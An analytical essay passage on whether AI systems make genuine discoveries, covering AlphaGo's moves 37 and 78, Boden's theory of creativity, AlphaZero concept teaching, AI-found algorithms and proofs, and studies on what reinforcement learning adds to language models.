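The prior of 0.0001 in the example is the number people usually quote about move 37. After the match, Google wrote that, based on its data, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture attributes the number to AlphaGo's own calculations. The number fits the policy network's job, which was to predict what a human would do in a given position.

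The figure therefore estimates how likely a human was to play the move, not how good the move was or how hard it was to find. Most moves with a probability this low would have been terrible, which is why strong players avoided them. AlphaGo estimated the move's quality separately, as the value *Q*, which Google's post does not include.

The estimate was still very low. After 36 moves, at least 325 points on the board were empty, so a player choosing among them at random would pick the point AlphaGo chose about once in 325 tries. That is some 30 times the probability the network gave for a strong player choosing it, so the network had in effect learned that people avoid such a move.

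The estimate may not be accurate. Silver and colleagues tested how often the network's first choice was correct, which is weak evidence of its accuracy for probabilities close to zero. The "human" in the estimate is also a typical strong player on an internet server, and a top professional might have been more likely to consider the move. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 estimate for the move Lee played to win game four.

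### How good the move was

Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) called move 37 decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*. He wrote that about a hundred moves after AlphaGo played it, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Silver also says that the pattern it made in the middle of the board eventually won the game.

Analysis by stronger programs has since confirmed that move 37 was good, but not that it won the game. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a freely available program much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo, first exchanges one other pair of moves and then plays the same shoulder hit.

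In *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer wrote that the program's estimate of who is winning hardly changes at move 37 or in the two or three moves around it. The developer added that both players had other options that were about equally good, and that Lee's reply was fine. Another participant, who had checked the game in KataGo, said that Lee's reply was the best available and that move 37 was very good but not optimal.

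The developer's evidence is better than Hassabis's on this point. A stone can turn out to be in the right place a hundred moves later even if another move would have led to an equally good game, so showing that a move was better requires comparing it with the alternatives. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional who commented on game two at the time, didn't mention move 37 when he explained the result. He blamed mistakes Lee made late in the game, when Lee was down to his countdown periods. Reflection's discovery clause requires better ways of doing things, and move 37 was at most slightly better than the ordinary moves.

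The developer also reports that a recent KataGo network, which learned from self-play, gives the move a prior of about 25% before any search. With a prior of 0.25, the surprising move in the worked example would have received its first visit after two simulations instead of 5,000. Move 37 involves no deep tactics, and its likely consequences are easy to see. It is hard to judge whether they will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, and professionals in 2016 had no feel for that in this kind of position.

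It is less clear whether any human had played a comparable move before. Silver says that people had not known about the idea, and Fan Hui had never seen it, but both were speaking from experience, not from a search of old games. The shoulder hit was a standard technique, and the move was new because AlphaGo played it one line higher than usual. KataGo's developer thinks the move is similar in kind to the surprising moves of human experts. The best professionals, in his view, also find moves that most strong amateurs would never consider, and programs have more of the same intuition.

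### Move 78

Lee was 3–0 down going into game four, and AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Then Lee, playing White, played a move in the middle of the board that professionals came to call "God's Touch". AlphaGo responded with a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180.

Maddison says that AlphaGo had given Lee's move 78 a one in ten thousand chance of being played. The selection rule makes such a low estimate a weakness, because AlphaGo used the same rule to search its opponent's replies. The search does not try a reply with a prior of 0.0001 until simulations have visited the preceding position thousands of times, and few positions deep in the tree receive that many visits. AlphaGo could find move 37 by examining one unlikely move from the position on the board, where its search was concentrated, but to foresee move 78 it had to find an unlikely move deeper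 in the tree.

This explains why AlphaGo did not anticipate the move, but not why it replied badly. Silver attributes the bad replies to what the team called delusions, which were gaps in AlphaGo's understanding of a position that lasted for tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed to play far beyond any human except when it had a delusion, which made its play far worse. This happened in about one game in five, so Silver had predicted a 4–1 result. In game four, AlphaGo's estimate still had it ahead for a while, then the estimate collapsed and it began to play strangely. Shortly after the match, Maddison was more cautious and said it was hard to work out exactly which weakness had caused the loss.

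Redmond called move 78 brilliant and credited it with the win. But if move 79 was a mistake, as Hassabis's diary records, then move 78 succeeded partly because AlphaGo missed a better reply. Like move 37, it is famous partly because of the game's result. The kind of position also matters. KataGo's developer says that the best programs are still weakest in sharp tactical fighting, where one exact sequence decides everything, and that professionals can occasionally out-calculate them there. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that Shin Jinseo, the top human player, has since beaten KataGo in two games out of three with a two-stone head start.

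Game five showed how hard it was to recognise a delusion from outside. AlphaGo played what looked like another mistake at move 48, and its developers became convinced that it was misjudging the position. It had predicted a win throughout, but they could check this only by letting the game finish, and they didn't realise it was right until the last few moves.

### AlphaGo Zero and what people learned

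A later version of AlphaGo beat strong human players 60–0. AlphaGo Zero was then trained without human games and used one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions. After each search, the training procedure adjusted the network's priors towards the moves that the search had favoured. If a search found a good move to which the network had given a low probability, the network would give it a higher one next time. In the 2016 program, the prior had continued to reflect human habits, however often the search favoured other moves.

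Silver describes this as the accumulation of millions of small discoveries. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero worked out the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people have refined over thousands of years. According to Silver, it found all the ones that humans played. It then began to replace some with its own variations, which human professionals later studied and adopted.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered these sequences without ever seeing human games, which suggests that human players had been right about a great deal. Move 37 was a single choice in a single position, so the sequences that AlphaGo Zero learned and later dropped are stronger evidence of something new. It replaced them with alternatives that won more often against a strong opponent over a very large number of games.

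Professionals started copying the programs before they understood them. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) describes players trying an early three-three invasion in tournaments, placing a stone on the third line from both edges of a corner, underneath an opponent's stone on the fourth. Experts might have thought the move ill-conceived two years earlier. The experiments had not yet produced consistent wins, perhaps because players did not know how best to follow up. DeepMind wrote the same year that players of all levels were testing new moves and re-evaluating "centuries of inherited knowledge".

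A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues cite, found that human professionals have played better since superhuman programs arrived. Dharna and colleagues attribute the improvement to players breaking away from traditional strategies, and Lanctot credits the programs' creative moves.

KataGo's developer guesses that most of the benefit to players comes from having a program that points out their mistakes quickly and consistently, as chess players have had for decades. He agrees that the popularity of different joseki has changed a lot, and thinks that the professionals who lost those 60 games would not fall behind so badly in the opening today. But a small opening advantage matters much less between humans than between programs, because humans make larger errors later.

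Both explanations could be true, but they predict improvement in different parts of the game. If new ideas were the main cause, players should have improved most in the openings, where they can copy a program's moves directly. If feedback was the main cause, the improvement should extend to the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat and memorised moves are little use. The measured improvement also depends on who or what grades the moves. If a Go program does, a player who memorises the openings it rates highest will get a better grade without understanding them any better.

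## What counts as a discovery beyond human knowledge

A Go player who doubts a program's new corner sequence can test it by playing it and counting the wins. Reflection's discovery clause requires new and better methods of this kind in computer work. Most improvements to computer work are more modest, though some of them are worth more money than a discovery would be.

### Four ways to do a piece of work

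Suppose a wholesaler has 300 unpaid invoices, and a customer sends one payment that covers exactly three of them without saying which. A clerk tries likely combinations on a calculator until three invoices add up to the payment. An AI system could do the task by following the clerk's steps in much the same order.

It could also do the same thing faster. There are 4,455,100 ways to pick three invoices out of 300, and an ordinary computer can calculate all their totals in a fraction of a second.

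Or the system could tune the method by starting with overdue invoices, since customers tend to pay their oldest bills first. It would usually finish sooner, but it would still be adding up one group of three invoices after another.

Finally, the system could use a different method. It sorts the invoices by amount, takes the smallest, and looks for two others that make up the rest of the payment, starting with the next smallest and the largest. If the total is too low, it swaps the smaller of the two for the next one up, and if the total is too high, it swaps the larger for the next one down. When the two meet, it starts again with the second-smallest invoice.

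For example, suppose the invoices are $20, $35, $50, $70 and $90, and the payment is $175. The system starts with the $20 invoice and gets totals of $145, $160 and $180 before it runs out of pairs to add. It then moves on to the $35 invoice and finds the match, $35 + $50 + $90, on its first attempt. Each failure rules out many groups at once. Because $20 + $35 + $90 is too low, $20 and $35 are also too low with any invoice smaller than $90. With 300 invoices, the system adds up at most 44,551 groups, about a hundredth of all possible groups of three.

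Only the better method could be a discovery, but it matters less to the wholesaler than having a computer try every group, which cuts an afternoon's work to a fraction of a second. The better method is a hundred times faster still, but the time it saves is too short for anyone in the office to notice.

Genewein and colleagues' list of AI achievements includes the conversion of Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Doing this so quickly is extremely valuable, but programmers already know how to do such conversions. A system could transform an industry by speeding up known work in this way without satisfying the discovery clause.

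### New to whom, and at what date

The sorting method might be new to the clerk, but programmers have known it for decades. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) calls an idea psychologically new if the person who has it never had it before, and historically new if nobody else had it before either. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, wanted to understand how minds produce ideas, so she cared mainly about the psychological kind. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves full credit even though Shakespeare wrote it first.

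If the "we" in Reflection's clause means people in general, the clause requires historical novelty. Boden says that kind of novelty holds only "so far as we know". A claim that nobody has considered a method covers everything anyone has ever written down, as well as many ideas that were never recorded.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom replied that this badly misrepresented what had happened. When his site listed a problem as open, it meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted his post.

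The searches were useful because mathematicians struggle to find an old result published in an obscure journal under a different name. In terms of the invoice example, GPT-5 had done a familiar task faster. The mistake was to treat one person's list as the record of human knowledge. A proof checker would not have caught this mistake, because it can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

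Psychological novelty is also difficult to establish for a language model, because the answer may have been in its training data. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that models reproduce some text word for word but also recombine what they have learned, and suggests asking whether a given output is a near-verbatim copy. That test is a reasonable start, but it cannot settle whether a method is new, because it would miss a known proof that the model had rewritten in different notation. Lin also warns that borrowing the structure of an argument without credit may be a more common problem than copying its words.

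The best test of psychological novelty is whether a system can reach a result that people have obtained but not published. Hassabis reports that Google DeepMind's "AI co-scientist", a group of agents that debate hypotheses, independently reached an explanation of antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. If the system had no access to their conclusion, the idea was new to the system but not to the world. This is good evidence that a system can make discoveries, but it doesn't count as a discovery under Reflection's clause.

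Patent law offers a more practical standard than either kind of novelty alone. Examiners compare an invention with the published record at a fixed date, then ask whether a competent specialist would have found it obvious at the time. Boden mentions a program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip in the early 1980s. The design received a patent, which requires that an invention not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art". The discovery clause could likewise require that a result be both new and non-obvious. If it required only newness, it would count many trivial results, since almost every spreadsheet contains some formula that nobody has written before.

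### Whether move 37 changed the game or explored it

Boden also distinguishes new ideas by how they arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds overlooked possibilities within an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules that define the space, allowing ideas that were impossible before. For example, Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring when chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms.

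If the rules of Go define the space, move 37 was exploratory, because it had always been legal. If the professional style of 2016 defines the space, the move broke a rule, but the change was small. Boden admits that no clear line separates exploration from transformation, because even a trivial rule change makes something new possible. She recommends counting superficial "tweaking" as exploration, which would make move 37 on its own exploration under either definition.

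The words "hadn't considered" do not fit the move very well either. Go teachers rejected fifth-line shoulder hits because such moves gave away territory, so somebody must have considered them. AlphaGo found an exception to that general judgment.

In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, makes a stronger claim about AlphaGo's play as a whole. She argues that the program radically transformed the conceptual space of Go, and so was responsible for transformational creativity. She points out that AlphaGo often left a standard corner sequence before what professionals considered its end, and gained by playing elsewhere. It also crawled repeatedly along the second line, despite a proverb that the second line is "the route to defeat". Halina compares such proverbs to functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual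 role. In a classic experiment, people have to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Few think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf, because they see it as a container, much as Go players had come to see the second line as a place to lose.

She doesn't think AlphaGo has the kind of insight that psychologists look for in animals. Such insight requires an ability to try out actions in the imagination, which she thinks AlphaGo's tree search provides, and a general understanding of how things work, which AlphaGo lacks. In Tibetan Go, for example, a player who occupies all four corners gets extra points. A human professional could adapt to this rule at once, but AlphaGo could not play the game successfully.

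Halina's paper also describes a failure to check whether a behavior was new. In 2002 researchers at Oxford reported that a crow named Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. The hook seemed to be an invention until others found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools naturally.

The weak point in Halina's argument is who did the transforming. The professionals changed their style of thinking, but the AlphaGo of 2016 never revised its human-like priors. AlphaGo caused the professionals' change, but a new telescope can also transform a science. AlphaGo Zero has a better claim to having done the transforming itself, since it replaced corner sequences that it had learned on its own.

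Others doubt that creativity is the right word. SciLogs' *Beyond the AI paradox* mentions the view that move 37 was simply an unexpected move from an algorithm designed to maximise its chances of winning. David Silver disagrees, saying in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that AlphaZero exhibits "the essence of creativity". The sceptical description is accurate, but Lee Sedol was also trying to maximise his chances of winning. The discovery clause does not depend on who is right, because it requires a method that is new and better, however the system came up with it. The greater difficulty is showing that move 37 was better, since later analysis found other moves that were about equally good.

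### Finding a strategy and inventing a game

Hassabis thinks "true original invention" would require a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it, like move 37. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says the equivalent in research is coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. He considers this much harder than solving a difficult problem, because "asking the right question is the hardest part of science". He would want to see several such inventions before he regarded a system as even a candidate for AGI.

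Reflection's clause does not ask for this. A better way of doing things presupposes that somebody has already decided what to do, so a new strategy for an old game is enough. Hassabis's standard is closer to David Silver's requirement that a superintelligence discover new forms of science. In the wholesaler's office, a system that met it might stop looking for better ways to match payments and propose that every invoice carry a code for customers to quote, so that nobody had to match anything. (Plenty of companies do this already, so the idea would be new only to the office.)

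An invented game would be harder to judge than a new strategy. A strategy can be judged by whether it wins, but people find out whether a game is worth studying by studying it for years. Boden expected this problem in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, predicting that AI would find it harder to evaluate new ideas than to generate them.

Hassabis also proposes training a system only on knowledge available by 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said in the interview that present systems clearly could not. In Boden's terms, this is a test of psychological novelty, because physicists have had the theory for over a century. Researchers could compare the system's answer with an accepted theory instead of having to judge whether a new idea is valuable, which is difficult. However, a single misdated modern textbook in the training data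 could spoil the experiment, and far less text survives from before 1910 than today's models learn from.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

For a discovery to expand human knowledge, people have to be able to learn from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treat move 37 as an example of something a machine knew and people did not. They looked for more such knowledge in AlphaZero's chess and tried to teach it to four of the world's best players.

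AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred continuation, several moves long, and inferior ones that it rejected. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a set of weights on the network's numbers that scores the positions in the preferred continuation higher than the corresponding positions in the rejected ones. They kept the weights as sparse as possible so that each concept used only a small part of the network's information. They searched for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since those positions were likely to involve something the program had learned recently.

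This produced far too many concepts, and most were familiar or useless. To check that a concept was teachable, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The team then checked for novelty by testing whether patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce a concept more accurately than patterns in grandmasters' games, and discarded 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

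The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
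| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems pointless until several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed and White better off, whereas White would be lost if the pawn had not moved. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so in Boden's terms the idea is mostly combinational. Commenting on the same concept, a grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's plans "not natural".

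All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the counts for the 13 concepts imply an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but less certain than reported. The study also had no comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, but think grandmasters do that anyway.

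The study's measure of novelty is also limited, because it compares AlphaZero's games with a sample of grandmasters' games, and players know many ideas that they rarely use in serious games. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that some of what a superhuman program has learned is unfamiliar to the best players, and that they can probably learn part of it from a few examples.

### New algorithms

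Recent algorithms are the AI results that best fit the phrase "better ways of doing things." An algorithm is a way of doing something, and mathematicians can often prove that one takes fewer steps than another.

Hassabis says that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their time multiplying them. Suppose one matrix has the rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and the other has the rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). The standard method multiplies rows by columns, so that the top-left entry of the result is *ae* + *bg*. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight in all. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that these seven are enough:

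$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=(a+d)(e+h) & m_2&=(c+d)\,e & m_3&=a\,(f-h) & m_4&=d\,(g-e)\\
m_5&=(a+b)\,h & m_6&=(c-a)(e+f) & m_7&=(b-d)(g+h)
\end{aligned}$$

The entries of the result are then:

- top left: *m*₁ + *m*₄ − *m*₅ + *m*₇
- top right: *m*₃ + *m*₅
- bottom left: *m*₂ + *m*₄
- bottom right: *m*₁ − *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₆

The top-right entry, for example, is *a*(*f* − *h*) + (*a* + *b*)*h*. The two *ah* terms cancel and leave *af* + *bh*, the same result as the standard method.

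Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, which isn't worthwhile for single numbers. It is useful because each letter can also stand for a block of numbers, and multiplying large blocks takes much longer than adding them. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks. Applying Strassen's method to the blocks, and again within each block multiplication, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the standard method.

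AlphaEvolve found a method that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind described this in 2025 as the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years. Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications, but it works only if *xy* always equals *yx*. That is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so nobody can apply Winograd's method repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method was new because it takes 48 multiplications and also works on blocks.

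Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 68.7 billion multiplications with the standard method, 13.8 billion with repeated use of Strassen's method and 12.2 billion with repeated use of AlphaEvolve's. The practical benefit is smaller than these counts suggest. AlphaEvolve's original method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers it would be slower than Strassen's at any size a computer could store. The mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon removed the need for complex numbers. Even so, AI chips have circuits designed for the standard method, and extra additions and data movement can easily cancel out a small saving in multiplications.

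AlphaEvolve's more useful results were less original than its discovery, which had little immediate use. According to the same announcement, it found a better way to divide the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which made that part of the program 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Engineers already knew that they could divide the work in different ways and that the choice affected speed, so this was tuning, which is very valuable at Google's scale.

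OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, from the autumn of 2026, goes much further in theory. Computer scientists compare methods by how the number of steps grows with the size *n* of the matrices. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps, Strassen's about *n*^2.81 and AlphaEvolve's about *n*^2.79. People had already lowered the exponent to about 2.37 by other means. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (2026) describes how OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25 in October, then proved in November that no method can have a lower one. Outside researchers have since proved the October result independently.

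The November result will save researchers from looking for an exponent of 2, which many had expected to find, but it doesn't give them a new method. The October result is a better method, but its exponent leaves out the constant factor in its running time. The methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large constant factors that they would be slower than the standard method on any matrix that fits in a computer. A lower exponent does not by itself mean that the new method avoids this problem.

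OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform follows the same pattern. The Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies, and software for sound, images and radio uses it constantly. The usual method takes about *n* log *n* steps for a signal with *n* samples. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported AI-generated algorithms that do very slightly better. In November OpenAI proved that the best possible number of steps, in the standard model of such calculations, is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. For a million samples, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method might take less than a quarter of the steps if its overhead were no higher. Engineers would need to determine whether it is.

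The most surprising of these algorithms solves the wholesaler's problem of finding three numbers with a given total, which researchers call 3SUM. The sorting method takes about *n*² steps for *n* invoices, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do substantially better. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this assumption with a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

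This comes close to the deepest kind of surprise Boden describes, which is surprise at an idea that seemed impossible. Specialists had considered faster methods for decades and concluded that none existed. Yet with 300 invoices the new method would save less than half a percent of the steps, even if each step took the same time as before. To halve the work, the wholesaler would need about 10^376 unpaid invoices, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The method is better than sorting by the test theorists use, but it is useless to the accounts department. Reflection planned to judge its progress by real-world value, so by its own standard the method's uselessness in practice should probably count for more.

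### Proofs, and who deserves the credit

A proof can answer a question without improving how people do something. In September 2026 OpenAI published its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Nobody had known the answer, so the result is historically new. But an engineer who simulates the air around a wing will run the same software as before. To satisfy the discovery clause, the proof would have to contain a technique that mathematicians can use on other problems.

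The dispute over credit is about that technique. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's system finished a proof using an approach that people had already worked out. If OpenAI is right, the system may have come up with the approach independently, though Buckmaster and Alpöge could still have had it first. The theorem itself is new on either account.

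On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof for the harder case with no outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the related Euler equations. Terence Tao wrote about both on his blog that month. AI also contributed heavily to these proofs, so the credit belongs to both people and machines, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

The division of labour is clearer for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Clark reports in *Import AI 480* that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on its third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The company then gave the system related open problems, and while working on them the system improved its original result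 twice.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2008. The startup's staff chose it, built the system that found the proof, and later picked the next problems. Strassen, Erdős and the theorists who formulated the 3SUM assumption played a similar part in the other results by deciding what was worth improving or proving. In 2026, AI systems have become very good at what Hassabis calls finding strategies, but people still posed the problems, which in his terms means inventing the games.

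## Whether the Go example carries over to computer work

The methods and proofs that AI systems found in 2026 came mostly from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a computer can check the answer. Reflection's prediction covers computer work in general, and its only example is a board game. The company never explained why Go should tell us anything about accountancy or marketing, but the argument it needs goes roughly like this:

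1. AlphaGo found new strategies through search and reinforcement learning.
2. Developers can train language models in the same way.
3. Computer work offers a usable reward, as winning does in Go.
4. When a system proposes an unfamiliar method, people can tell whether it is good.
5. Such systems will therefore find new and better methods across computer work.

AlphaGo's record supports the opening claim well enough, though AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are better evidence than move 37. The claims about training, rewards and human judgment are each true of some computer work and doubtful for the rest, so the argument gives reason to expect discoveries only in work where they all hold.

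### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Reinforcement learning often starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The model attempts a problem several times, a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure makes the better attempts more likely. A common procedure called GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

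$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

- *r* with *i* attached is the reward for attempt *i*: 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- mean(*r*) and std(*r*) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
- *A* with *i* attached is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others' is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

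AlphaGo's search was better at trying unlikely options than a language model is during training. Its exploration bonus favoured neglected moves, so it could eventually try a move that its policy network gave a probability of one in 10,000. A language model in training produces answers with the probabilities it already assigns them. If it makes eight attempts at each problem, a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear in about one of every 1,250 sets of attempts.

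Reinforcement learning may therefore only make a language model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. The base model solves each problem 1% of the time. After training, it solves problem A 80% of the time but never solves problem B.

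| | Average for one attempt | Average for 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 40% | 50% |

Anyone who wanted a quick answer would prefer the trained model, but with enough attempts the base model can solve more problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, and the base models caught up and usually overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. In one experiment they followed a single model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

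| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once on the 2024 AIME, a contest for American high-school students. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model still limits a model's reasoning ability after this kind of training. They found that a model could exceed this limit by learning from a stronger model's written solutions, but that requires a stronger model to exist already.

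They also explained why Go might be different. A language model can produce far more possible answers than there are moves in Go, so a learner that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. Training therefore has to start from a model that already writes sensibly. Such a model can earn rewards, but it stays close to what it already writes, because most departures are nonsense and earn none.

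### Objections to the evidence, and later experiments

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports an advantage for reinforcement learning at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading each model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. They found sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. Lucky answers probably explain only part of the base models' lead.

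Another reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that prolonged reinforcement learning reaches solutions the base model cannot find even with extensive sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, checked this question by question in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). They gave each model at least 1,024 attempts per question, and often several thousand. Out of 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once.

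Some of those 223 changes must be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in thousands of attempts could succeed or fail on a rerun. But chance alone would not produce more than three losses for every gain. The 48 gains still matter. On three kinds of puzzle, including a hard version of graph colouring (colouring a network so that no two linked points match), an earlier ProRL model kept its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts shown. On another graph-colouring task, it answered 96% of questions at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

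In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what reinforcement learning changes inside an answer. They used 120 AIME problems on which it had raised a small model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised the rate to 13.2%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an even larger effect, in which setting the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained version.

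Another of Zhang and colleagues' tests suggests that the training taught the model something useful. When they inserted the token the base model ranked highest at the same positions, the success rate was only 14.7%. The trained model had learned which choices to make at a few decisive points, and the base model did not favour those choices on its own.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new reasoning strategies. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had seen. The language has rules for replacing a string of letters with a single letter. If *ae* becomes *c*, and *bc* becomes *a*, then *bae* becomes *bc* and finally *a*. The model first practised single replacements, and then reinforcement learning rewarded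 it for reducing long strings to the right letter. The hard problems were too long to solve one replacement at a time within the model's limit of 256 tokens.

The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had begun to use valid shortcuts such as replacing *bae* with *a* directly. Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model that simplified logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty with 40 problems each, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4, all with shortcuts that nobody had shown it. It also used a shortcut that the training had never required, and did so correctly in seven of nine cases.

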